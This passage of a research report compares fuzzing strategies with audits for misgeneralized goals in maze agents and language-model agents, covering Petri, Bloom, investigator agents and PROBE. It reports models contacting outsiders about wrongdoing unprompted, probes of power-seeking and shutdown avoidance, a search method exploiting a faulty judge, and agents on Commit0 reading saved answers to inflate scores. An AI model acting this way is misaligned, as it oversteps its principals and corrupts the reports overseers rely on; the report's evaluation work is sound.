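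If repeats are allowed and the chances stay fixed during the draw, a batch contains about 230 copies of the top level and 26 levels chosen for staleness. The second-ranked level appears in about one batch in five. Without repeats, the top level appears once, the second-ranked level appears in about nine batches out of ten, and nearly all the rest are chosen for staleness.

This also determines which levels ACCEL mutates, because it edits the levels it has just replayed. With repeats, about 230 of the 256 edited levels have the same parent. Without repeats, nearly every edited level has a different parent, but few of the parents have high regret.

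The earlier estimate that copies of one distinguishing level could fill the buffer in 12 rounds assumed that every copy reproduced in each round. If the level ranks first and ACCEL keeps all its descendants, filling the buffer takes fewer than 20 replay rounds when batches are drawn with repeats. Without repeats it takes roughly 100, because most descendants have to wait to be selected for staleness. These estimates are rough, and they assume that the edits preserve the misplaced cheese and that the mouse doesn't learn in the meantime. Training in the cheese games lasted about 6,100 rounds, which is long enough in either case, so ACCEL's success with very rare distinguishing levels is plausible with or without repeats.

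### Levels solved half the time

*Learnability* favours levels that the agent sometimes solves. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the level's score is

learnability = p × (1 − p)

The score is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. This suits training because an agent that never succeeds in a level has no successes to learn from, and one that always succeeds has little left to learn there. The rule's developers proposed it in 2024 after finding the usual estimates of regret unreliable. In their tests, it outperformed domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL.

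Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. The formula suggests a serious problem, because the more consistently the mouse pursues the proxy, the less likely the learnability rule is to select levels that expose it. A mouse that reliably runs to the corner never reaches cheese in a distant side passage, so its success rate p is 0 and the level scores the same as one the mouse has mastered.

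Learnability could still help with agents whose goals vary from maze to maze, such as the one Mini and colleagues studied. Levels with p near 0.5 would show where the agent switches from one goal to the other. Finding them takes many runs, because an estimate of p from ten runs has a standard error of about 0.16 when p is 0.5.

### One seed for each kind of behaviour

A *quality-diversity archive* divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps only the best seed in each. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, repeats three steps:

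1. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate its seed.
2. Run the result and find which cell its behaviour belongs to.
3. Store the new seed if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the seed already there.

If the search finds 10,000 mazes in which the mouse runs to an empty corner, all in one cell, the archive keeps only one. The search then picks that cell for mutation no more often than any other. A regret-ranked buffer could fill up with the other 9,999. Like the archive, AFL limits redundancy. For each slot in its coverage map, it marks the smallest and fastest file that reaches the slot, and it usually skips files it doesn't need for full coverage.

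Choosing the cells is the difficult part. QDFuzz, the quality-diversity method in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, relies on descriptions of behaviour that people design for each task, which they consider an obstacle to using it elsewhere. For the mouse with four possible goals (the cheese, dish, lamp and corner), a cell could record which goals share a place and where the mouse stopped. The four goals can be grouped into shared or separate places in 15 ways. For each grouping, the mouse could stop at any place that holds a goal or at none of them, which gives 52 cells. This archive is new to this report and is small enough to search thoroughly.

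### Throwing seeds away

A search can also save runs by deleting seeds that look unproductive. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz pruned so strictly that they ran out of seeds early in the benchmark. Kang and colleagues report that both finished within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker, while MDPFuzz, whose pool of seeds grew, kept finding crashes.

CureFuzz's results suggest how this happens. It found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in each of five repetitions, and it started each with exactly 1,000 seeds, which suggests that it retired each seed after one crash. This rule keeps the fuzzer from repeating itself, but it also stops it from searching near each failure, where a different failure might be only one edit away. AFLFast instead leaves a seed in the queue and reduces its energy as its path becomes common.

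PLR's buffer has a fixed size, so it must also delete levels. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest chance of replay, but only if the new level's score is higher. A level with zero regret can't enter a full buffer, because no stored level has lower regret. This excludes the intermediate level in which the cheese is no longer in the corner but is still on the mouse's route.

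Kang and colleagues conclude that the fuzzers explore different regions because their crash-causing starts barely overlap. They suggest training a classifier to match each seed to the fuzzer most likely to succeed with it. The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study defines a start by its exact numerical values, and two searches of the same region would rarely generate identical ones. Comparing two repetitions of the same fuzzer would show how much overlap to expect by chance. The differences between the fuzzers' clusters of crashes are better evidence that the fuzzers find different things.

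### Choosing seeds for a fixed agent

The rules disagree most when the agent has stopped learning. Suppose a mouse usually runs to the corner but sometimes takes cheese near its start. The best possible return is 0.98 in each of these four invented mazes:

| Where the cheese is | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| On the route to the corner | 100% | 0 | 0 |
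| Near the start, off the route | 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| In a distant side passage | 0% | 0.98 | 0 |

With a temperature of 0.1, ranking by regret gives the last maze 99.9% of the draws that depend on rank. Learnability selects only the third maze. Sensitivity, unlike the other two rules, could select the second maze if the test edit moved the cheese off the route.

Ranking by regret is a poor choice here because nothing lowers the top score. Jiang and colleagues warn that if a level's score doesn't fall as the agent revisits it, sampling may narrow to a few levels. In training, the score falls because the agent learns, but a mouse that no longer learns fails in the same maze every time, so the search would keep returning to a failure it had already found.

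Edits could produce a new top-ranked level, but that level may not reveal anything new. When a corner-seeking mouse misses cheese that is d steps away, its regret is 0.999ᵈ⁻¹, so the top-ranked level is the one with the nearest cheese. That level gets 1,024 times the weight of the runner-up, even if its cheese is only one step closer. During training, this can help correct the mouse by giving it repeated practice where it fails, but an auditor needs only a few examples of each failure before looking for another kind.

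PLR's original score is useful for an audit because a tester can compute it without knowing the best possible return, which the max-latest estimator can't supply for a fixed policy. If the mouse's value network has learned to expect a reward at the corner, its prediction will be badly wrong when the corner is empty. Such an error is plausible, since Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun's critic gave its highest values just before the end wall. But a network that had learned to predict failure there would show no error. The score also stays high however often the tester revisits the level.

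Favouring rare paths, as AFLFast does, keeps the search from returning endlessly to one failure, but its usefulness depends on what counts as a path. If every sequence of squares is a separate path, almost any change to the walls creates a rare one, and the rule hardly distinguishes between levels. The rule works better when it counts outcomes instead. Suppose the mouse reaches the corner in all of 10,000 runs. The cheese and dish are both there in 9,900 runs, only the dish is elsewhere in 90, and the cheese is elsewhere in 10. Weighting each outcome by 1/f, where f is the number of runs with that outcome, gives the three outcomes about 0.1%, 10% and 90% of the energy. As the search finds more mazes of the last kind, their share falls without anyone deleting a seed.

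For a fixed agent with an unknown goal, the most promising approach is therefore to combine an archive of outcomes with more mutations for levels in cells the search has seldom reached. Within each cell, the tester could keep the level where small edits most often change the mouse's destination. This criterion is close to sensitivity but needs no reward function, so it would still work where the designers don't trust the reward.

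The archive can't create a cell for an object or property that nobody recorded, so some of the budget should go to random levels, chosen without regard to the cells. Random testing's strong showing in the benchmark suggests that this share needn't be wasted. (No experiment has tested this combination on misgeneralized goals. The set of mice with known wrong goals proposed earlier could compare it with regret ranking, using the same edits and the same number of runs for both.)

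## When the search stops finding anything new

A search's archive of outcomes fills quickly at first and then slowly. The search has reached *saturation* when more runs add almost nothing new by the coverage signal in use. Saturation can mean that no faults are left. It can also mean that the edits can't produce a level that exposes a remaining fault, or that they produce one but the signal doesn't register the fault.

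### Flat curves that hide a fault

Suppose every maze in the corpus has the cheese in the corner, and the search uses identity edits, which can't move it. A corner-seeking mouse has zero regret in every maze. A record of outcomes gets one entry for "stopped in the corner with the cheese" and perhaps another for mazes with no route. The search saturates almost at once, and running it longer adds no new entries and never exposes the wrong goal.

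Measuring coverage by the squares the mouse visits would keep the curve rising for much longer, but the cheese would still be in the corner of every maze.

A fuzzer's *reachable coverage* is the code that its inputs can reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code outside this coverage, and that no method can decide in general whether a piece of code is reachable. A maze editor's reach is easier to check, because a tester can list what each edit changes and see that none moves the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if no available level can distinguish the goals, designers may need a different approach, such as an agent that recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

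Now suppose the edits can move the cheese, but the tester records only where the mouse stops. The mouse stops in the corner every time, so the record still has one entry. The search generates levels that expose the wrong goal but discards them because they add no new entry.

Mice with planted wrong goals can help tell these cases apart. If the search can't expose a mouse trained to seek the corner, its failure to find anything wrong with the real mouse is no evidence of a good goal. The tester can then check whether any level it generated had the cheese elsewhere. If none did, the edits are at fault, and otherwise the signal is. (A search can also go flat because it has discarded its seeds too readily, as CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did.)

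### Fuzzing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies statistics from ecology to saturation in fuzzing. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest won't catch every species, but can estimate from the catch how much is missing. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is a property the tester records, such as the input's path through the program. The paper's main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample hold nearly all the information about the missing species.

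The central formula is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes:

chance that the next run shows a new species ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of runs so far, and f₁ is the number of *singletons*, species that have appeared exactly once. If 10,000 runs include 5 singletons, the estimated chance that the next run finds a new species is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, so finding one should take about 2,000 more runs. This works because, if we set aside one of the 10,000 runs at random, its species would be missing from the other 9,999 only if it was a singleton, and the chance of that is 5 in 10,000.

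Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The table compares the estimate with the time since the last discovery, which AFL normally displays.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 0.0007% | 0.00008% |
| Estimated wait for the next new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |
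| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Discoveries had become about ten times rarer, but a tester judging by the last row would think that the search had sped up.

A related formula estimates the total number of species by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week the estimate had fallen to 5,408, and AFL had found 5,392. The early estimate was about 18% higher than the later one, but it correctly indicated that AFL had more paths to find.

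The Good–Turing estimate also gives an upper bound on the risk of an undetected fault. Suppose the tester includes the failure test's verdict in the definition of a species, so that a failing run and a passing run never count as the same species. If no run has failed yet, every failing species is still undiscovered, so the next run can't be more likely to fail than to show a new species.

This limit is only as reliable as the test for failures. Böhme compares the problem to misidentification in ecology, where experts shown two pictures of bumblebees correctly judged whether they were the same species only 60% of the time. The limit also covers only what the search can generate, just as an ecologist's net misses insects smaller than its mesh.

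### What would count as a species of goal

The estimate is useful only if the tester chooses the species well. For a mouse, a species could be one of the 52 outcome cells described earlier, which combine the arrangement of the objects with the place where the mouse stopped. Counting every wall layout as a species instead would make nearly every run a singleton and keep the estimate close to 1. If the tester recorded only the stopping place, the singletons would soon disappear and the estimate would fall to zero.

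Böhme's method also requires each input to belong to the same species every time. For programs that behave inconsistently, Böhme suggests treating the source of variation as part of the input. For a mouse that chooses actions partly at random, the input would be the maze plus the random numbers behind its choices.

Even with well-chosen species, a low estimate only limits how often new outcomes occur and can't rule them out. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, 10,000 random levels have about a 90% chance of including none. The estimate could therefore be tiny and correct even for a mouse that fails in every distinguishing level.

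### When the search changes its own odds

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each species has a roughly constant chance of turning up. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because each new file it keeps makes it more likely to find similar ones. An estimate based on past singletons can therefore be too low for what the search is about to find.

In the libjpeg-turbo test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour, then surged. Forecasts missed an earlier jump too. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. From the first hour on, the forecasts were within about one percentage point. Böhme argues that the bias shrinks as discoveries slow and the corpus stops changing.

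The jump could be much larger in a search for wrong goals. In the earlier example of binomial edits, about 1 in 1,500 edited copies of an ordinary level were distinguishing, compared with about 35% of edited copies of a distinguishing level. The chance of exposing the wrong goal therefore rises about 500-fold once the search finds and edits its first distinguishing level, and no count of earlier singletons could have predicted this rise.

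Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) analysed this bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and proposed two kinds of correction. The *Reset* estimator starts counting singletons from when the fuzzer added a recent seed. The *Mean Local* estimator averages separate Good–Turing estimates for each seed's mutations, weighted by the chance of picking each seed. The estimate is 1 for a seed that the fuzzer has never mutated, and 1/(n + 2) for a seed with n mutations but no singletons.

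For example, suppose the search is equally likely to pick any of three seeds. The first has been mutated 1,000 times with two singletons, the second 500 times with none, and the third is new. Their estimates are 0.002, about 0.002 and 1, so the average is about 0.33. A tester using this rule wouldn't declare saturation until the search had tried the new seed. In the 2021 experiments, Mean Local worked best, while Reset sometimes gave estimates that were too low.

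Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the opposite direction. When the species are pieces of code, a single run can show many at once. In their example, the hundredth run enters a part of the program that no run has visited and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so their estimate is 3/100.

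In tests on eight programs, the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. On the database program SQLite, the chance of new coverage fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimator detected this after 7.2 minutes, while Good–Turing took 356 minutes. The same correction would matter for rival-goal pairs, since one run can separate several pairs.

Both estimators still greatly overstated the risk of bugs, because most newly reached code isn't faulty. On four programs with known bugs, the new estimator's average error was between 39 and 348 times the true risk. Overestimating is safe for a tester who wants an upper limit, but a search may have to run far longer than necessary to reach a chosen limit.

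Estimating how much a search could find is harder. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that coverage feedback prevents accurate estimates of the maximum coverage a fuzzer can reach. A more modest approach is to stop when discoveries become too slow to justify continuing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes.

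### The cost of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the returns diminish. They ran the fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries in a fixed time, so the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional discoveries. If each doubling finds one more kind of failure, finding five more takes 32 times as many runs.

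Finding the same vulnerabilities again takes much less computing power than finding new ones. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer would need less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that took it 5 hours and 40 minutes on one machine.

Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by taking the records of ordinary runs and dividing the times by 512, as if all the machines shared every new seed instantly. Real machines would do worse. In a preliminary test, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their seeds scaled little better than 32 blind ones.

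The pattern also depends on a few discoveries being very common and many being very rare, with each perhaps half as common as the one before. It doesn't hold when all are equally likely or when only one is left. If the only remaining failure occurs in one level in 100,000, 10,000 random levels have a 9.5% chance of including it and 20,000 have an 18% chance, so doubling the number of levels nearly doubles the chance. Extra levels therefore help a tester looking for one particular wrong goal more than a tester trying to collect many kinds of failure.

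For three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with AFL, new seeds came even more slowly than the law predicts. For another, the XML library libxml2, discoveries sped up unexpectedly, and when the researchers continued for three months, they found two separate phases of steady growth. A tester who stopped during the first phase would have predicted too few discoveries.

The law also depends on the fuzzer staying the same. One researcher commenting on the results noted that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. In a saturated maze search, adding one new edit that moves the cheese could help more than adding any number of machines.

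### What a clean record proves

A tester can avoid the problem of adaptive search by running a separate test on levels sampled independently at random. If the agent fails in a share p of such levels, its chance of passing n of them in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails in 0.1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, and an agent that fails more often has a smaller chance. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is standard arithmetic, not a result from the fuzzing papers.

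Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula that Böhme cites, gives 1/(n + 2), or about 0.033% here. This is an average that assumes all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, whereas the 0.1% figure is a cautious upper limit.

The limit applies only to levels from the source the tester sampled. Suppose the tester uses the original generator, which puts the cheese outside the corner in one maze in 100,000. A mouse that fails in all of those mazes still has a 97% chance of passing every test. The tester would be right to conclude that it fails in less than 0.1% of the generator's mazes, but it could still fail in most mazes if someone later put the cheese in random places. To learn how often it fails then, the tester has to sample mazes with randomly placed cheese.

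The runs must also be independent. A hundred runs in each of 30 mazes make 3,000 runs but test only 30 layouts. Levels that a search produced by editing earlier levels aren't independent either. If the failure test detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.

Reaching a low limit takes a long time with a slow simulator. At the benchmark's rate of one CARLA run every 18 seconds, 3,000 runs take 15 hours. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs, or two months.

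### When regret stops falling

A regret-guided search can also stall, as described earlier, on levels where regret can't fall. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation* and illustrate it with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. It gets 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. Across both versions of the maze, it can't do better than choosing at random, which averages 0. An agent that knew the correct arm would get 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't reduce it.

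The training set also includes ordinary mazes, where the agent can see what it needs and gets 0.9 for reaching the goal. Its regret there is at most 0.9, even if it fails completely. A teacher that always picks the mazes with the highest regret will therefore keep replaying the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

Their remedy, an algorithm called ReMiDi, works in rounds:

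1. Train the agent and teacher until neither can gain by changing strategy alone.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that it could encounter in the levels the teacher chose.
3. Set those levels aside and train a new teacher on the rest. The agent learns only from runs that leave the fixed situations.
4. Repeat until the teachers have covered all the levels.

In the example, the agent learns to choose at random in the T-mazes in the first round and to solve ordinary mazes in the second. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the agent's regret on the levels set aside and never raises its worst regret on the others. The agent may still fall short of the best possible result on those other levels, because the behaviour already fixed can limit what it does there. Covering every level is also infeasible in practice. In their experiments, ReMiDi significantly outperformed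 standard regret-based training where much of the regret was unavoidable.

An auditor could borrow the idea without training anything. After recording a group of similar failures, the auditor would exclude that group and search for the highest regret among the remaining levels. This would keep both unavoidable failures and known ones from using up the budget. (No published test of this procedure appears in these studies.)

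### Forecasting failures from near misses

A clean record treats every pass alike, but some passes are closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, even if the model usually refuses. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*, p. Their method has three steps:

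1. Measure p for every query in a small test, either from the model's own output probabilities or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to predict the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the highest p is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so that ten times as many queries halve the exponent. If the pattern continues, the highest p will be about 10⁻², or 1%, among 10,000 queries and about 30% among a million. The tester can predict this even if no answer in the small test was bad.

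Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

They also studied misaligned actions by generating 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical model. The advantage was smaller where a forecast was most needed, on questions where that probability never exceeded 0.5 in the small test. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. Forecasts of how many prompts would cause a misaligned answer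 were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler model.

The method assumes later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match a model's behaviour elsewhere.

For a mouse, p could be the probability of missing the cheese in a given maze. Mini and colleagues studied an agent that sometimes chose the cheese and sometimes the corner. Such an agent might produce a useful range of values. But a mouse that always seeks the corner has p = 0 in every solvable maze where the cheese is on its route and p = 1 where it isn't. If a sample contains only mazes of the first kind, p is always 0 and there is no trend to extrapolate, so forecasting would be least useful for the most consistent wrong goals.

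### What a tester can claim at saturation

A tester can try every level if the set is small enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze by moving the cheese. If the mouse always takes the same action in the same situation, 122 runs show exactly which cheese positions it reaches from that start in that maze, but any claim about other mazes needs further evidence.

For a larger set, a defensible report might contain these statements (the numbers are invented):

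- The edits could move every object independently, and the last 20,000 runs produced no new outcome.
- The same search, with the same number of runs, exposed 18 of 20 mice with planted wrong goals.
- In a separate test, the mouse reached the cheese in all 3,000 solvable mazes sampled at random from a generator that places the cheese anywhere.

The third statement supports an upper limit of about 0.1% on the mouse's failure rate in such mazes. The first two support a weaker conclusion, that the search would probably have exposed a wrong goal similar to the planted ones. If the two mice the search missed both sought the lamp, the tester should report this, because the search is then poor evidence about that goal.

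None of this would show that the mouse has the right goal, because it might be seeking a property, such as a colour, that only the cheese had in these mazes. Adding an edit that recolours objects would do more to reveal such a goal than running the saturated search for another month.

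## Searching scenarios for language-model agents

For an agent built on a language model, a level is a written scenario that includes the agent's instructions, a task, tools, files, and messages from other people. For example, the agent might work for a company and have to summarize documents before a meeting, one of which contains evidence of fraud.

Each part of the search loop changes for language-model agents. The seed is a scenario described in ordinary language. A second language model edits the scenario, and often also plays the other people and simulates the tools. The edits have no fixed size, since adding one sentence may change almost nothing or turn the scenario into a different one. The run produces a transcript, which a third model usually scores.

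Regret has no direct counterpart for language-model agents. A program can calculate the shortest route to the cheese, but nobody can calculate the best possible response to evidence of fraud, and people may disagree about what it would be. Most systems score how strongly the agent showed some behaviour, such as deception. This score can be high even when the agent had no acceptable option, whereas regret is zero in a maze with no route to the cheese. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes a scenario generator that always gives the agent an alternative, because otherwise risky behaviour would show only that the agent had no other choice.

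### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes seed instructions that describe a situation or behaviour to explore.
2. An "auditor" model plans a scenario for each seed. It writes the standing instructions for the *target*, the model under test, and invents tools for it to use.
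3. The auditor talks to the target, playing the users and making up the tools' results. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A "judge" model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

Rolling back is the step most like a fuzzer's mutation, because it keeps the start of a conversation and changes the rest. But the auditor itself chooses which branches look promising, and Petri runs the seeds in parallel, so a discovery from one seed doesn't guide the search from another. Variety comes mainly from the list of seeds. Anthropic first tested 14 models with 111 seeds, and acknowledged that this was too few seeds to explore many unusual cases.

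One of those tests came close to a search for rival goals. The researchers gave models routine work in fictional organizations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. The researchers then changed one factor at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the organization's leaders weren't complicit, and when the wrongdoing was harmless.

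Yet some models tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. These scenarios work like distinguishing levels, because a model that only wants to prevent harm has no reason to report sugar in candy, but one following a familiar story about exposing a company might. Anthropic suggests that such stories may influence the models more than a consistent wish to reduce harm. The evidence is mixed, because making the wrongdoing harmless did reduce reporting, and a model might have misunderstood what it read.

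Changing one factor at a time is harder with language-model agents than in a maze. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor invents new files and new replies in each run, so two runs of the same scenario can differ in many ways besides the intended edit. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute vary 12 features of the environment and fit a statistical model to estimate how much each contributes to unsanctioned behaviour.

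### Bloom

Petri looks for behaviours that nobody has specified in detail, while Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a known behaviour occurs. In Bloom, one model studies a description of the behaviour, a second writes scenarios, a third plays them out with the target, and a fourth scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of runs that score at least 7.

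A "diversity" setting controls the edits. At 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten different scenarios and four altered versions of each. Bloom writes all of them before it runs the target, so the target's behavior can't affect which scenarios are altered.

Small changes to a scenario mattered most when the average score was in the middle of the range. Scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour stayed that way after small changes, while those in between might or might not produce it. In a goal search, these in-between scenarios are worth editing because they may show what makes the agent switch from one goal to another.

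Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models instructed to behave oddly, such as by flattering the user or becoming more and more cheerful. Bloom clearly separated nine of them from ordinary models. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, which the ordinary model did just as often. The results also depended on which model played out the scenarios. The gap between the increasingly cheerful model and the ordinary one was about one point with GPT-5 and about six points with others.

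Bloom has since become part of Petri, whose development the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over from Anthropic. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version of Bloom turns a description of a behaviour into seeds and scoring criteria, which Petri then uses.

### Investigators that avoid their own earlier prompts

Petri and Bloom give instructions to existing models. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train a model to search. The work comes from Stanford and the research lab Transluce. Their investigator receives a response y that the researchers want to see and writes a single prompt x to produce it. Training has three stages:

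1. Collect the target's responses to ordinary prompts, and train the investigator to work backwards from response to prompt.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each response, and train it to prefer those that make the response more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier investigators would have written.

The reward in the third stage is

log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

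where p is the target's probability of giving response y to prompt x, q is the probability that the earlier investigators, averaged together, would write x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first investigator often learned just to ask the target to repeat the phrase. The penalty made that strategy costly, and the next one learned to open with a topic or summary that led naturally to the phrase.

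When any response that fit a description counted as a success, the investigators got the target to make false statements of fact 85% of the time and to show a range of strange behaviours taken from a psychology manual more than 80% of the time. These rates measure how well the investigators search, not how often the target behaves this way with ordinary users. If a model repeats a phrase because someone asked it to, that is no evidence about its goals.

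According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce has since worked on this problem by proposing a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit a description, and by training agents to find realistic prompts that bring out rare behaviours.

### A reward for reaching new states

The 2026 system closest to a coverage-guided fuzzer is an auditor that poses as a customer of a flight-booking agent. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, gave the agent eight tools, for tasks such as searching and booking, and 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars. The auditor sees only the agent's replies. Its reward has four parts:

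reward = violations + a × progress + b × novelty + c × plausibility

- **Violations** count more if they are severe. The first time the agent breaks a rule in a conversation earns full credit, the second earns half, and later ones earn nothing.
- **Progress** rewards the first time a conversation reaches a given stage. Reaching a booking or cancellation earns more than reaching a search.
- **Novelty** rewards violations of rules that the agent has seldom broken so far in training.
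- **Plausibility** penalizes messages that a real customer wouldn't write, such as long reports.

The progress term works much like code coverage because it rewards reaching a place where faults are possible, even if the agent does nothing wrong there. During training, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the weight on novelty rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

In 50 new scenarios, the best of the trained auditors got the agent to break 12 of the 20 rules at least once. A much larger model without this training got it to break 7, and random scenarios only 1. Auditors that produced more violations didn't always cover more rules. One version produced 1,914 violations per 100 conversations across 11 rules, while another produced 836 across 12.

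Most of the rules the agent never broke applied to actions it rarely took. Over 90% of its tool calls were searches, and it made at most three bookings in any evaluation. In one conversation, the auditor kept asking to book for eight passengers, but the agent never made a booking, so it could not have broken the rule on group size.

It is unclear how much the coverage-like terms helped. Mishra and colleagues report that all the versions of the reward that gave credit for separate rules covered the same number of rules, to within one. In a later comparison with stricter scoring, the best auditors covered 11 rules, while a larger model that simply played a cooperative customer covered 12 because it completed more bookings. Getting the agent to finish its ordinary work may therefore be an effective way to reach deeper states.

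### When the search fools the judge

The stricter scoring was necessary because the judge used during training was often wrong. Programs checked 16 of the rules, but this judge, a language model, checked the other four. Two people labelled 208 of its decisions and agreed with it on only 39.6%. For the rule that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, none of the violations it reported in this sample was real.

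One training method exploited this weakness. Its apparent violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a programmed check confirmed none of them. A fuzzer has less of this problem because persuasive text can't make the operating system report a crash.

Bloom's best judge did much better: its scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. But Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions using its earlier mistakes, and nobody had optimized those transcripts to score highly. A judge that is reliable on ordinary transcripts may be much less reliable on those a search selects, because the search also favors transcripts that the judge wrongly scores highly.

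A programmed check of the agent's actions is harder to fool and can catch faults that don't show in its reply. For example, when the auditor asked for a flight without giving a departure city, the booking agent asked for the city but also sent the search tool a request with that field missing, which broke a rule. However, few goals can be checked this simply.

### Whether any of these is coverage

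The table compares the four systems.

| System | What it varies | What it keeps | What it scores | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Messages, tools and tool results | Transcripts, sorted by concern | Many behaviours, using a judge | No measure of its own; people write the seeds |
| Bloom | Whole scenarios and altered versions of them | Every transcript in the set | One chosen behaviour, using a judge | A model rates the variety of the finished set |
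| Investigator agents | A single prompt | The trained investigators | The chance of a chosen response | A prompt that earlier investigators were unlikely to write |
| PROBE | A customer's messages | The trained auditor | Broken rules, weighted by severity | A first visit to a stage, or a rarely broken rule |

AFL stores an input when the run does something new, then builds on that input. None of these methods does this. Petri and Bloom rely on a list of topics and a judge's score. The investigators' penalty measures the novelty of the prompt, so two very different prompts count as a success even if they expose the same behaviour. PROBE records what the run reached, but it uses the record to train the auditor. Its stages and rules also come from a list that people wrote, so an agent with an unlisted goal could follow all 20 rules.

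Asking a model for variety is a poor substitute for feedback. *The Shadow Self* reports that model-written scenarios usually fell into a few patterns, even when the researchers made the model's word choice more random. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes a loop that does use feedback, in which one model rewrites a scenario until another judges its conflict sharp enough. But the second model judges only the scenario, not what the agent did in it.

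Tools for reading transcripts might provide a better record. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system that splits each run into actions, summarizes each action without the details of the task, and places similar summaries close together on a map. The system then highlights actions that are more common in one group of agents than in others, and a person decides whether they are a problem. This helped reveal a behaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. Agents taking a coding test called Commit0 could find the correct answers in the project's saved history, which had inflated the scores of five models.

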